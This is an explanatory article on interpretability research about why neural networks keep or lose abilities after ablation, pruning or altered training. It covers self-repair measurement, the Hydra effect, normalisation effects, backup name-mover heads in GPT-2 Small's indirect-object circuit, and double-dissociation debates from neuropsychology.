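# Inferring what a modified neural network can do: original ability or substitute after ablation, pruning or altered training

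## What surviving behaviour can and cannot show

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts in small steps until the network does well on a set of examples. Researchers and companies often switch off part of a network to find out what that part does, delete weights to make the network cheaper to run, or change the training to keep an ability from forming. When they test the modified network, it quite often still does the task.

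A modified network may still perform a task for more than one reason. The original computation may have survived the modification. Another computation, already present in the network, may have been sufficient on its own. Or the network may have since learned a new way to do the task. A test score is compatible with all three explanations, but they lead to different conclusions. A developer who has tried to delete knowledge of how to make a toxin needs to know whether the old ability is still there. A researcher who claims that a certain group of neurons does a network's arithmetic needs to explain how the network can still do arithmetic without them.

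### The parts of a transformer

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each vector as a running sum, called the residual stream, as it passes through the model. Every layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it. That output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

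Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information from one token position to another. In "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a head can carry the fact that "keys" is plural forward to the position where the model must choose a verb. The heads of a layer work side by side, and each adds its output independently of the others. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, also known as feed-forward layers) move nothing between positions: they apply the same function to each position separately, as the summary in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) sets out. Before each attention or MLP step, normalisation rescales the stream to a standard size. Writing r for the stream, and simplifying the notation of *Failure by Interference* (2025) a little, one full layer computes:

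r′ = r + Attention(Norm(r))

r″ = r′ + MLP(Norm(r′))

After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

The residual stream is a sum, so one can delete a head's output without directly changing the other terms. But later heads and MLP layers take the altered sum as input, after normalisation rescales it, so their outputs change too. Sometimes these changes make up for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair.

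### Ways to modify a network

Ablation replaces the output of a component in a trained network with another value, often zero, without further training. Many machine learning papers use the word more loosely, for an "ablation study" that leaves out a newly designed module to justify including it. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) separates that practice from ablation that aims to find out how a network works inside. Pruning permanently removes weights, neurons, heads or whole layers, usually to save memory and computing time. Retraining is any further training after a modification. Altered training is a change developers make while the network is still learning, such as hiding part of the training signal or penalising a certain internal structure.

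What an evaluator can infer from surviving behaviour depends on whether the weights could change after the modification. After ablation, or pruning without retraining, the weights don't change further, so whatever now produces the behaviour was already in them, even if it was inactive. If the network is retrained, it may have learned new computations, and the evaluator has to consider those too. With altered training, the weights were changing throughout, and the network may never have had the usual mechanism. The "original" is then the mechanism found in a different network that was trained in the ordinary way.

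### Behaviour, capability and mechanism

A network's behaviour is its output on the inputs it gets. Its capability is what it can do on a defined task under stated conditions, and a mechanism is the internal computation that produces a behaviour. Cognitive scientists have drawn a related distinction between performance and competence since the 1960s. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Good performance and competence can each occur without the other, as when a student passes by cheating or a competent student panics and fails.

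Millière and Rathkopf cite a study by Hu and Frank, who used two methods to test whether language models are sensitive to grammar. They asked the model which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. Models often did better when the probabilities were compared. Answering a question about grammar requires more than tracking grammar, so a model that tracks grammar well can still fail to answer correctly.

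Inferring a mechanism from behaviour is harder still, because very different systems can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) treats this as a reason never to infer competence from output alone. A network can also contain several mechanisms for the same behaviour, so speaking of "the" mechanism assumes there is only one. Millière and Rathkopf describe experiments on small transformers that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. In one, a general method for adding had already formed, but memorised answers interfered with it until later training removed them. In another, fully trained networks contained more than one algorithm for the same sums. *Failure by Interference* reports something similar for errors with balanced parentheses, where faulty mechanisms overshadow sound ones.

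### Why behaviour may survive

Suppose an evaluator modifies a network and the score holds up. There are six explanations to consider:

- The modification missed the original mechanism, which still does the work.
- A parallel mechanism was already working alongside the original, and it is good enough alone.
- A backup component, which contributed little before, now contributes a lot because its input has changed.
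- Retraining built a new mechanism out of the remaining weights.
- Under altered training, a different mechanism formed in place of the usual one.
- The network no longer does the task in the intended sense, but a shortcut is enough to pass the test.

Surviving behaviour can come from both the original ability and a substitute. Ablation or pruning may destroy half of a mechanism and trigger a backup that does the lost half's work, and a few hours of retraining may then strengthen both the surviving half and the backup.

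Dropout, a common training method, encourages parallel mechanisms by switching off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that a network with enough capacity can guard against this by copying information into several units, with just enough copies to withstand the fraction switched off in training. Removing one copy from such a network shows very little, because the others still carry the information.

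BERT, an early language model, is a well-known example of a model that uses shortcuts. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, it relied partly on word overlap, a rule by which a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. By that rule, "the dog chased the cat" implies "the cat chased the dog", but such errors barely lower the score on a test with few pairs of this kind. *Representation in large language models* (2025) uses the case to ask what good scores reveal about competence.

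### One pair of scores, six histories

A hypothetical network must choose between "is" and "are". It has two routes, A and B. Each contributes to the difference between the correct verb's logit and the wrong verb's, and the network answers correctly when the two contributions sum to more than zero. On a test of 1,000 sentences, half of which need "is", the network gets 950 right (95%). After an evaluator cuts route A, it gets 930 right (93%).

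The table gives six histories that fit these scores. Its numbers are contributions on a typical sentence. The contributions vary from sentence to sentence, so every version still makes some mistakes.

| What happened | A before the cut | B before the cut | B just after the cut | B at the final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B was the original mechanism all along | +0.2 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| A and B worked in parallel | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
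| B was a backup | +3.0 | +0.1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Retraining built B | +3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +2.0 |
| B formed because developers blocked A from the start of training | no cut | no cut | no cut | +2.0 |
| B is a shortcut | +3.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |

In the row with altered training, the 95% comes from a twin network that was trained normally and uses route A, because the altered network has no "before" state to measure.

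Four of the rows with +2.0 in the last column describe a real ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. No test of the finished network can separate them, because they differ only in their history. To tell a parallel route from a backup, the evaluator must also measure B in the intact network, since B stays at 2.0 if it is a parallel route but rises from 0.1 to 2.0 if it is a backup. The evaluator can identify the retrained version only by having tested it between the cut and the retraining, when it scored 50%, the same as chance. To identify the network with the blocked route, the evaluator needs the twin.

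Testing for the shortcut requires different sentences. Suppose route B matches the verb to the nearest noun. That works for 980 of the 1,000 sentences and fails for 20 like "The keys to the cabinet", where the nearest noun is singular but the subject is plural. On these, B pushes towards the wrong verb, but A outweighs it in the intact network. Before A is cut, the network gets 932 of the 980 ordinary sentences right and 18 of the other 20. Afterwards, it gets 930 of the ordinary sentences right and none of the others. Overall accuracy falls only from 95% to 93%, even though accuracy on the only sentences that required grammar falls from 90% to zero.

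### Why behaviour may disappear

A large drop in the score is no easier to interpret. If a network's score falls from 95% to 50% after a modification, the ability may have been removed, so that nothing in the weights encodes it any longer. It may instead have been suppressed, meaning that the weights still encode it but something keeps it out of the output. For example, a later component may cancel the answer, or fine-tuning may have taught the model to give a different one. To help tell removal from suppression, researchers can train the modified network briefly and compare how fast it regains the ability with how fast a model that never had the ability learns it.

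The remaining possibility is collateral damage, where the modification spares the mechanism in question but breaks something else that the test depends on. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a base model (one without training to follow instructions) that cannot answer a psychological test in the required format, but may show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Similarly, a model that can no longer reply with a single letter because of damage will fail multiple-choice tests that require one, even if it can still work out the answers.

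Removing parts of a model also appears to often damage more than the ability being studied. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for attention heads whose removal makes a model talk like a person with aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain injury. Earlier lesion methods had often produced machine noise instead, such as loops and stray brackets. The researchers trained a classifier to tell aphasic speech from these "model scrambles" and used it to guide the search. Across 42 combinations of model, task and type of aphasia, their method found a suitable set of heads 38 times, and the other four attempts ended in scrambles. A rival method that pursued the classifier's score more aggressively succeeded only 23 times, and 12 of its 19 failures were scrambles. All of these broken models would have scored poorly on a grammar test, but a scrambled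 model's low score is no evidence about grammar in particular. Even the successful lesions were not fully specific, since the heads behind different types of aphasia overlapped considerably.

### Lesion studies and the double dissociation

Researchers were comparing damaged networks to injured brains, and debating what damage can prove, before language models existed. Neuropsychologists infer how the mind works from what patients can no longer do. If a patient fails at one task but manages another, this is called a single dissociation, and it is weak evidence that the tasks rely on separate mechanisms. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, compare it to a bad knee that lets a person walk but not run, since both use the knee but running puts more strain on it.

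In a double dissociation, one patient loses one ability but keeps another, and a second patient shows the opposite pattern. For decades, researchers took this as strong evidence for two separate mechanisms. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes a classic pair of patients. One could read every regular word and made-up word but only 47% of irregular words. The other could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. The obvious interpretation is that one mechanism looks up whole words, another applies spelling rules, and each patient had lost a different one.

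Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, showed that the inference can fail. His small simulated network pronounced 40 words by way of their meanings. It had no separate modules for concrete words like "bed" and abstract words like "loss", but the concrete words had more features of meaning. When he cut connections near the spelling input, the network mostly lost abstract words. When he cut connections to the "clean-up" units, which tidy up a partly formed meaning, it mostly lost concrete words, because their richer meanings relied more on those units. Both patterns occur in real patients. One patient read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, while another read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words.

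Bullinaria doubts that this refutes anything. The two places Plaut damaged contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so in his view the disagreement is about what "module" means. He also warns that very small networks produce double dissociations by accident, because a single unit can matter so much that it acts as a module, and that these effects fade as the network grows.

But Malharin and colleagues report that random damage to either of Plaut's pathways could produce either deficit, so the result does not depend only on choosing two convenient places to cut. They then built a simpler network with no hidden layer, trained ten versions, made ten copies of each and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. At every level of damage, removing connections from spelling to meaning hurt abstract words more in most copies and concrete words more in some. Removing connections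 within the meaning layer hurt only concrete words, so a partial division of labour had emerged. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* explains such opposite deficits in a network with a single mechanism as the two tails of a bell curve, which anyone will find by damaging enough networks and writing up the extreme cases. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, extend the warning to networks damaged before they learn.

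The cognitive scientist Chater concludes that double dissociation fails as a general rule of inference, though a particular deficit can still be evidence against a particular theory, and this seems right. Researchers who ablate a language model are in a better position than neuropsychologists because they can repeat the lesion exactly, undo it, and record every unit while the network runs.

Researchers began to use that advantage systematically in the late 2010s. Morcos and colleagues silenced units in image classifiers and found that a unit's selectivity, the degree to which it responds to one kind of image, was a poor guide to its importance. The correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablation was 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in a larger one for photographs. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a DeepMind post by Morcos and Barrett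 (2018), illustrates the finding with "cat neurons", which are easier to interpret than other neurons but no more important. It also reports that networks that had only memorised their training images broke down sooner under deletion than networks that coped with new ones.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, came closer to addressing the problem of substitutes. In a network that read handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy, removing one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing another lowered it by 1.4. Removing some pairs of units did more damage than the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that each unit could partly compensate for the loss of the other. Removing only one at a time would have made both look dispensable. Meyes and colleagues also alternated between removing filters from one of the two most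 important layers of VGG-19, a much larger image classifier, and retraining the network. Even with about 80% of that layer's filters gone, accuracy returned to within four points of the original, and most of each recovery took a single pass through the training data. The accuracy figures don't show how much of what the network needed was still present in the remaining filters and how much it learned during that pass.

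## Measuring how much the rest of the network compensates

When a researcher ablates an attention head without changing the weights, two measurements together show how much the rest of the network compensates. The direct effect is the amount the head's own output adds to the answer's score. The total effect is how much that score changes after the ablation, once every later component has responded. If nothing else in the network changed, the score would fall by exactly the direct effect, but it often falls by much less.

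### The calculation

The residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can split the final logit into shares. In the last normalisation step, the network divides the finished stream by a scale factor. It then takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries to get each token's logit. If the researcher keeps the scale factor at its recorded value, each head and MLP layer has its own share of the logit, called its direct effect, and the shares add up to the whole logit, give or take a constant.

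Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare the two effects in roughly these steps:

1. Run the intact network on a text. Record the logit of the correct next token and the head's direct effect on it.
2. Replace the head's output and run the network again, letting all later components respond.
3. Record the new logit and the direct effect of the replacement output.
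4. Subtract the change in direct effect (ΔDE) from the change in the logit.

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. This assumes that the replacement output has no direct effect of its own. That is nearly true of the method they used, resample ablation, which replaces the head's output with its output on unrelated text.

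A network can keep an ability after ablation without any self-repair. In the hypothetical network with two routes for choosing between "is" and "are", if routes A and B work in parallel and each contributes 2.0, cutting A lowers the score from 4.0 to 2.0. The score falls by A's full direct effect, so self-repair is zero, yet the network still picks the right verb. If B is instead a backup that rises from 0.1 to 2.0 when A is cut, the score falls from 3.1 to 2.0. That drop of 1.1 is 1.9 less than A's direct effect of 3.0, so self-repair is 1.9. Accuracy would be much the same in both cases.

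The result can also be negative. If ablating a head that helped the correct answer lowers the logit by more than the head's direct effect, later components do worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. Breakage and repair can occur together, and the formula gives only their net effect. The formula is also of little use for early components, which mostly supply information to later ones and add almost nothing to the logit directly. Ablating one can do great damage even though it had almost no direct effect to repair.

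### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared direct and total effects throughout a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated whole attention layers and MLP layers, one at a time. For each ablation, they replaced the layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn and averaged the results, because a single replacement gave very noisy results.

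For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may also break later layers that depend on it.

Two changes later in the network accounted for this compensation. In the examples McGrath and colleagues illustrate, ablating an earlier attention layer made attention layer 20 contribute far more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. The late MLP layers also changed. In the intact model they lowered the logit of the most likely answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less. Counteracting what earlier components have written is called erasure, and its weakening after an ablation is called anti-erasure.

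Across all the prompts, compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit of compensation against the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance between prompts. The fitted slope was below one at every layer past the thirteenth, so ablation still did some harm on average.

The balance between the two changes shifted with depth. When the researchers ablated an early layer, later attention layers accounted for most of the compensation. By layer 23, almost all of it came from MLP layers that opposed the answer less. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, but little had replaced the ablated layer's contribution, so "Hydra", which suggests new heads growing back, is a poor name for the effect at that layer.

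### Single heads on ordinary text

Factual prompts are a narrow sample of language, and removing a whole attention layer is a large change. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For most of the Pythia and GPT-2 models, they used a million tokens from The Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and code. Each head has a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so they focused on the 2% of tokens where that effect was highest.

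Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, in every model family. Repair was partial on average, so ablating a head still lowered the logit a little. But it varied too much between tokens to support a claim such as "late heads are 70% repaired". Across 5,000 tokens, repair for a single head of Pythia-410M ranged from almost none to more than the head had contributed, in which case the model did better without the head. One head with a substantial direct effect showed no clear relation between that effect and the damage from removing it.

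How much repair matters depends on the researcher's purpose. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than all the others, so a researcher who only wants to know which ones belong to a circuit will still find most of them even when repair hides half the damage. However, uneven repair can cause borderline components to be wrongly included or excluded. A researcher who wants to measure how much a component contributes cannot simply use the fall in the logit.

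### Repair by normalisation

Some of the heads that showed self-repair were in the last layer of Pythia models. These models run each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, so no other head or MLP comes after a head in the last layer. Only the final normalisation step can compensate for its removal.

Write r for the final residual stream, S for its scale factor, and w for the weights that turn the stream into the correct token's logit. In the intact network:

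logit = (w · r) / S

Ablating a last-layer head changes the stream by Δh, and the scale factor becomes S′:

new logit = (w · r + w · Δh) / S′

The direct effect uses the old scale factor, so w · Δh equals S × ΔDE, and w · r equals S × logit. Putting these in and subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the logit is 15, the direct effect changes by −0.5, and the scale factor shrinks slightly, so that S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and the second is 1.02 × −0.5 = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21, so self-repair is −0.21 + 0.5 = 0.29. More than half of the head's contribution seems to have been restored, although no other component took over any of it. The remaining contributions grew by 2% because they were divided by a smaller scale factor.

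The scale factor tends to shrink because it is proportional to the length of the stream. A head with a high direct effect usually writes in the same direction as other components, so removing its output shortens the stream, and output from an unrelated text is unlikely to lengthen it again. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 90.66% of the tokens where the head mattered most. The percentage was higher when the researchers replaced the head's output with zeros or an average instead.

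Normalisation also enlarges the logits of wrong answers. If the correct token's remaining logit is 14.5 and a wrong token's is 13.5, a 2% increase adds 0.29 to the first and 0.27 to the second, so the correct token's lead grows by only 0.02. An evaluator who scores the gap between two logits will therefore see much less repair by normalisation than one who scores a single logit.

The amount of compensation measured also depends on how the evaluator defines the direct effect, so two researchers could report different amounts from the same ablation without either making a mistake. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the usual estimate, which holds the normalisation's scale factor fixed, with one that subtracts a head's output from the final stream and recomputes the normalisation. In GPT-2 Small, the two differed by 49%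 of the average effect. The difference vanished in a version of the model they had fine-tuned to work without this rescaling. By the recomputed definition, the direct effect in the example above would be a fall of 0.21 rather than 0.5, and there would be no self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that in many layers, normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They advise against treating this figure as precise. On some tokens the normalisation effect was many times the direct effect, which made a plain average meaningless, so they capped each token's percentage at 0 and 100. They say the 30% could almost as easily mean that normalisation outweighed the head's direct effect on 30% of tokens.

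Later studies of other tasks attributed less of the self-repair to normalisation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) altered one or two neurons that were central to judging statements true or false, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the later components they checked. The figure may be low partly because they scored the gap between "true" and "false". In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) reran their ablations of GPT-2 Small with every normalisation step fixed at its scale in the intact model, and known backup heads kept about 80% of the importance they had gained. Normalisation can produce self-repair on its own, but it doesn't account for most of what researchers have measured on these tasks.

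### Freezing later components

A researcher can separate the sources of repair by freezing later components and then unfreezing them one group at a time. The researcher first records each component's output in the intact network. During the ablated run, a frozen component outputs its recorded value regardless of its input. Unlike an ablated component, it still makes its ordinary contribution, but it can't respond to the ablation.

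With everything frozen, including the final scale factor, the logit changes by exactly ΔDE. Suppose ΔDE is −0.50. The researcher unfreezes the scale factor and the fall shrinks to 0.40, so normalisation compensated for 0.10. Unfreezing the later attention heads reduces the fall to 0.32, and then unfreezing the MLP layers reduces it to 0.20, which is the total effect. The heads therefore compensated for 0.08 and the MLP layers for 0.12. These last two figures can depend on the order of unfreezing, because heads and MLP layers take each other's output as input, so it is sensible to try both orders.

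Rushing and Nanda used a test of this kind to show that normalisation had any effect. They froze everything after the ablated head, then froze everything except the normalisation, and found that a considerable part of the logit came back. For the remaining repair, they added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads, did the same for all later MLP layers, and attributed what was left to normalisation.

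Accounting and freezing can disagree, as Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found in a study of six Pythia models. The models had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name of the other person. The score was the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The researchers removed heads that copy the right name, aiming to take away about 0.8 logits of direct effect in every model. Then they froze heads whose contribution had risen in response (backup heads), and after that also froze heads that normally push the right name down. Three of the six models show the pattern, in logits:

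| Model size (parameters) | Direct effect removed | Fall in score, nothing frozen | Fall with backup heads frozen | Fall with backup and opposing heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The smallest model's number is negative because it scored slightly better after losing the heads. Freezing both groups brought back nearly all of the missing damage, so most of the repair had come from them. Repair was much weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model, where the remaining heads appeared to have barely reacted, since the accounting showed their direct effects rising by only 0.07 in total. Yet freezing 34 of them lowered the model's score by another 0.30. This may be because some heads helped while others did harm, so their changes cancelled in the sum. Frozen heads also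 pass their old output on to later components, which the accounting of direct effects misses. A small net response can therefore hide a reaction that the behaviour depends on.

In the two larger models, when both groups are frozen, the score falls by more than the direct effect that was removed. The responses that were still free must therefore have lowered the score on balance, which was not visible in the natural run.

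As a control, Gupta and colleagues froze heads that had responded little in the same way. Without this control, an evaluator can't be sure that the extra damage comes from preventing a response rather than from mixing old outputs into a new run. The evaluator also needs to measure the removed direct effect again in each frozen run. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, this effect shifted by about 0.05 because the researchers had turned one head down instead of off, and that head still reacted to the others.

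Their comparison of model sizes shows that results from a small model may not hold for a larger one. The score did not fall at all in the three smallest models, but more than half of the damage remained in the three largest. The researchers also found compensation without ablation. When they crudely rounded the weights of ten heads in the 410-million-parameter model, the heads lost 1.70 logits of direct effect, but the score fell by only 0.54.

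### Neurons that stop opposing

Freezing whole MLP layers shows that they contribute to repair, but a layer contains thousands of neurons. Rushing and Nanda studied anti-erasure in individual neurons. For example, if an early component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later one reacts by subtracting 0.7, together they add 0.3. Removing the early component also removes this −0.7 response. The logit therefore falls by 0.3 although the direct effect was 1.0, which makes self-repair 0.7.

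Researchers ablated an attention head just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M and, for each token, identified the neuron in that layer that compensated most for the ablation. Usually this neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit, and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole nearly always raised the logit, so measuring only the layer's total effect would not have revealed that some of its neurons were lowering it.

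A few neurons accounted for much of the compensation. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, and in over 40% of the cases examined, a single one made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect. The neurons responsible varied, however. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was greatest, so deleting a fixed handful would not disable repair in general. The researchers estimate that about 40% of neurons in the layer change a little after an ablation, some up and some down, and that these changes largely cancel. In Llama-7B, typically only the top repairing neuron was one that opposed the answer, so sparse anti-erasure can explain only part of the repair there.

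Attention heads can also lower the logit of an answer. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied a head in GPT-2 Small that does this when the model is about to predict a word that has already appeared in the text. In "All's fair in love and war", the model leans towards a second "love" after "and", and this head lowers that word's logit. If earlier heads that promote a word are ablated, this head suppresses the word less, which offsets part of the loss. In the task with the two names, this head and another like it accounted for 39% of the self-repair among later heads. Most of the rest came from heads that had little effect before the ablation and then began to copy the right name.

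### What the size of the repair leaves open

Suppose an evaluator ablates a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and finds self-repair of 0.3. At least three quite different events could have produced it:

- A later head that contributed nothing before now contributes 0.3.
- An MLP layer that used to subtract 0.4 now subtracts 0.1.
- The final scale factor shrank by about 2%, and the logit was originally 15.5.

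When a behaviour survives the ablation of a head, another component may have taken over the head's job. Alternatively, an MLP layer that was suppressing other contributions to the behaviour may now suppress them less, so the behaviour survives on contributions that were already there. Most real cases are probably mixtures. When Gupta and colleagues ablated ten heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 XL, the compensation came to 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of that, the other heads and MLP layers for 0.51, and normalisation for the small remainder.

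McGrath and colleagues use two toy networks to show that a component's total effect can be zero whether or not the network uses its signal. In the first network, a later component always cancels an earlier one exactly, so the output is zero with or without the earlier one. In the second, the later component does nothing until the earlier one fails, and then supplies the missing amount. Ablating the earlier component changes the output of neither network, even though the first never used its signal and the second depends on it so much that it has a replacement. As with parallel routes and backups, only a measurement in the intact network can distinguish the two cases.

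Even the direct effect measured in the intact network can mislead. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently remove the output of earlier heads. An earlier head may therefore have a large measured direct effect even though little of its output remains in the final residual stream. Ablating that head does little harm, so the formula gives a high value for self-repair, but it would be odd to conclude that the network had restored an important ability.

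Researchers disagree about how to describe the network's response to ablation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that ablation does not recruit other parts of the network, and that the apparent compensation is the release of an opposition already present in the intact model. A single figure for self-repair cannot settle the dispute, because both accounts are compatible with a figure of any size.

### Why a network would compensate at all

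Nobody has established why self-repair exists. A model in normal use never loses a layer partway through a sentence, so the ability to compensate for a missing one seems to use up weights for no benefit. The researchers who first described backup heads, in GPT-2 Small, suspected that training with dropout was responsible. Dropout can't be the general explanation, because Chinchilla also repairs itself and was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture, without having tested it, that training itself may occasionally break a component, and that a network able to withstand this would have an advantage while learning.

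Rushing and Nanda favour a hypothesis they call iterative inference, in which each layer refines a draft answer held in the residual stream. If several heads can do a job, the earliest does it and adds a signal to the stream that the job is done. If that head is ablated, the signal is missing, so the next capable head does the job. In support, they found that some heads contribute less when the researchers add a copy of the head's own output to its input, as the hypothesis predicts. When they gave the backup heads the stream that the usual name-copying heads read, the backup heads also began copying names. However, the network does not seem to compensate at all for losing heads that handle very basic operations, such as looking up the previous token, and some known circuits have steps that only particular heads perform. The hypothesis may therefore hold for only some tasks.

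Repair could also be a by-product of a useful process that is always running. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that during ordinary processing in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they removed it, the next layer sometimes pushed in the same direction as the missing output. In training checkpoints of OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through and had begun to appear by 21%. The researchers suggest that a layer writes several possible interpretations of a token and the next layer, which has more context, removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this directly.

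Gupta and colleagues suggest something similar about the heads that suppress answers. In their smaller models, the right name's lead over the other name rose too high in the middle layers and then fell, and suppression may have developed to correct the excess. The larger models showed no overshoot and had less suppression to release, which would fit their weaker repair. But the evidence is a correlation across models and training stages, and the overshoot disappeared when the researchers scored the right name against the whole vocabulary instead of the other name.

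Constant correction between neighbouring layers does not seem to fully explain self-repair. Patrawala and colleagues found no sign of this correction in GPT-2, the model family in which researchers first noticed self-repair.

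## Finding which components carry the behaviour after a removal

Measuring self-repair shows how much a network compensates for a removal, but not which components compensate. To find them, a researcher has to compare what each component does before and after the removal. Much of this work uses one model, GPT-2 Small, and one task, because researchers know in unusual detail which attention heads perform it.

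### The Mary and John task

The task is the one Gupta and colleagues gave the Pythia models. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this indirect object identification, or IOI, because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object of the second clause. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 Small does this. The paper scored the model by the same margin, the gap between the two names' logits. The margin averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

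A model can solve the task by listing the names so far, crossing out any name that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that together perform most of this computation. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry that information to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from "John". Name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 instead lower the logit of the name they attend to. McDougall and colleagues later studied head 10.7 as an example of copy suppression.

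Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The margin fell by only 5%, much less than they expected. When they measured direct effects again, other heads were now writing the right name. They called the eight strongest of these backup name movers. The term "backup" describes what these heads do after the removal, but they are not all the same kind of head. In the intact model, four closely resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two mostly copied the subject.

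A description of a circuit can leave out its backup heads and still seem accurate. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the two opposing heads, by replacing the output of every head outside it with an average. Its margin was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's fell short by 0.46. To catch such omissions, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, which should respond alike if the circuit is complete. The 26-head circuit passed this test when they removed random groups or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the groups that would expose the largest difference, its margin differed from the full model's by as much as 3.09, so even the larger circuit does not fully explain how the model responds to damage.

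### More damage together than apart

Gong and colleagues repeated the removal with a single sentence template and replaced the heads' outputs with zeros. Under these conditions the intact margin was 2.57. They compared the damage from removing heads one at a time with the damage from removing them together:

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate falls in margin | Fall when removed together |
|---|---|---|
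| The three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| The eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone does little damage because the other group is still there. Removing both does 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals added together. For a random group of eleven heads, the combined damage was about equal to the sum of the separate damage. The model still chose the right name 71% of the time without the eleven heads in the two original groups, so other components must contribute too.

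Gong and colleagues could run this comparison because Wang and colleagues had already identified the backups. An evaluator who knows only the three name movers faces about three trillion ways to choose eight heads from the other 141. Testing every group is impractical, so the evaluator needs a way to score heads individually.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues call their method conditional co-ablation. It works as follows:

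1. Choose the components whose loss is to be studied, here the three name movers. These are the primary set.
2. Ablate each remaining head by itself, with the primary set present, and record the size of the change in the output.
3. Remove the primary set and record the output, which becomes the new baseline.
4. Ablate each remaining head again, with the primary set still removed, and record the size of the change from the new baseline.
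5. Subtract the first change from the second, and rank the heads by this growth.

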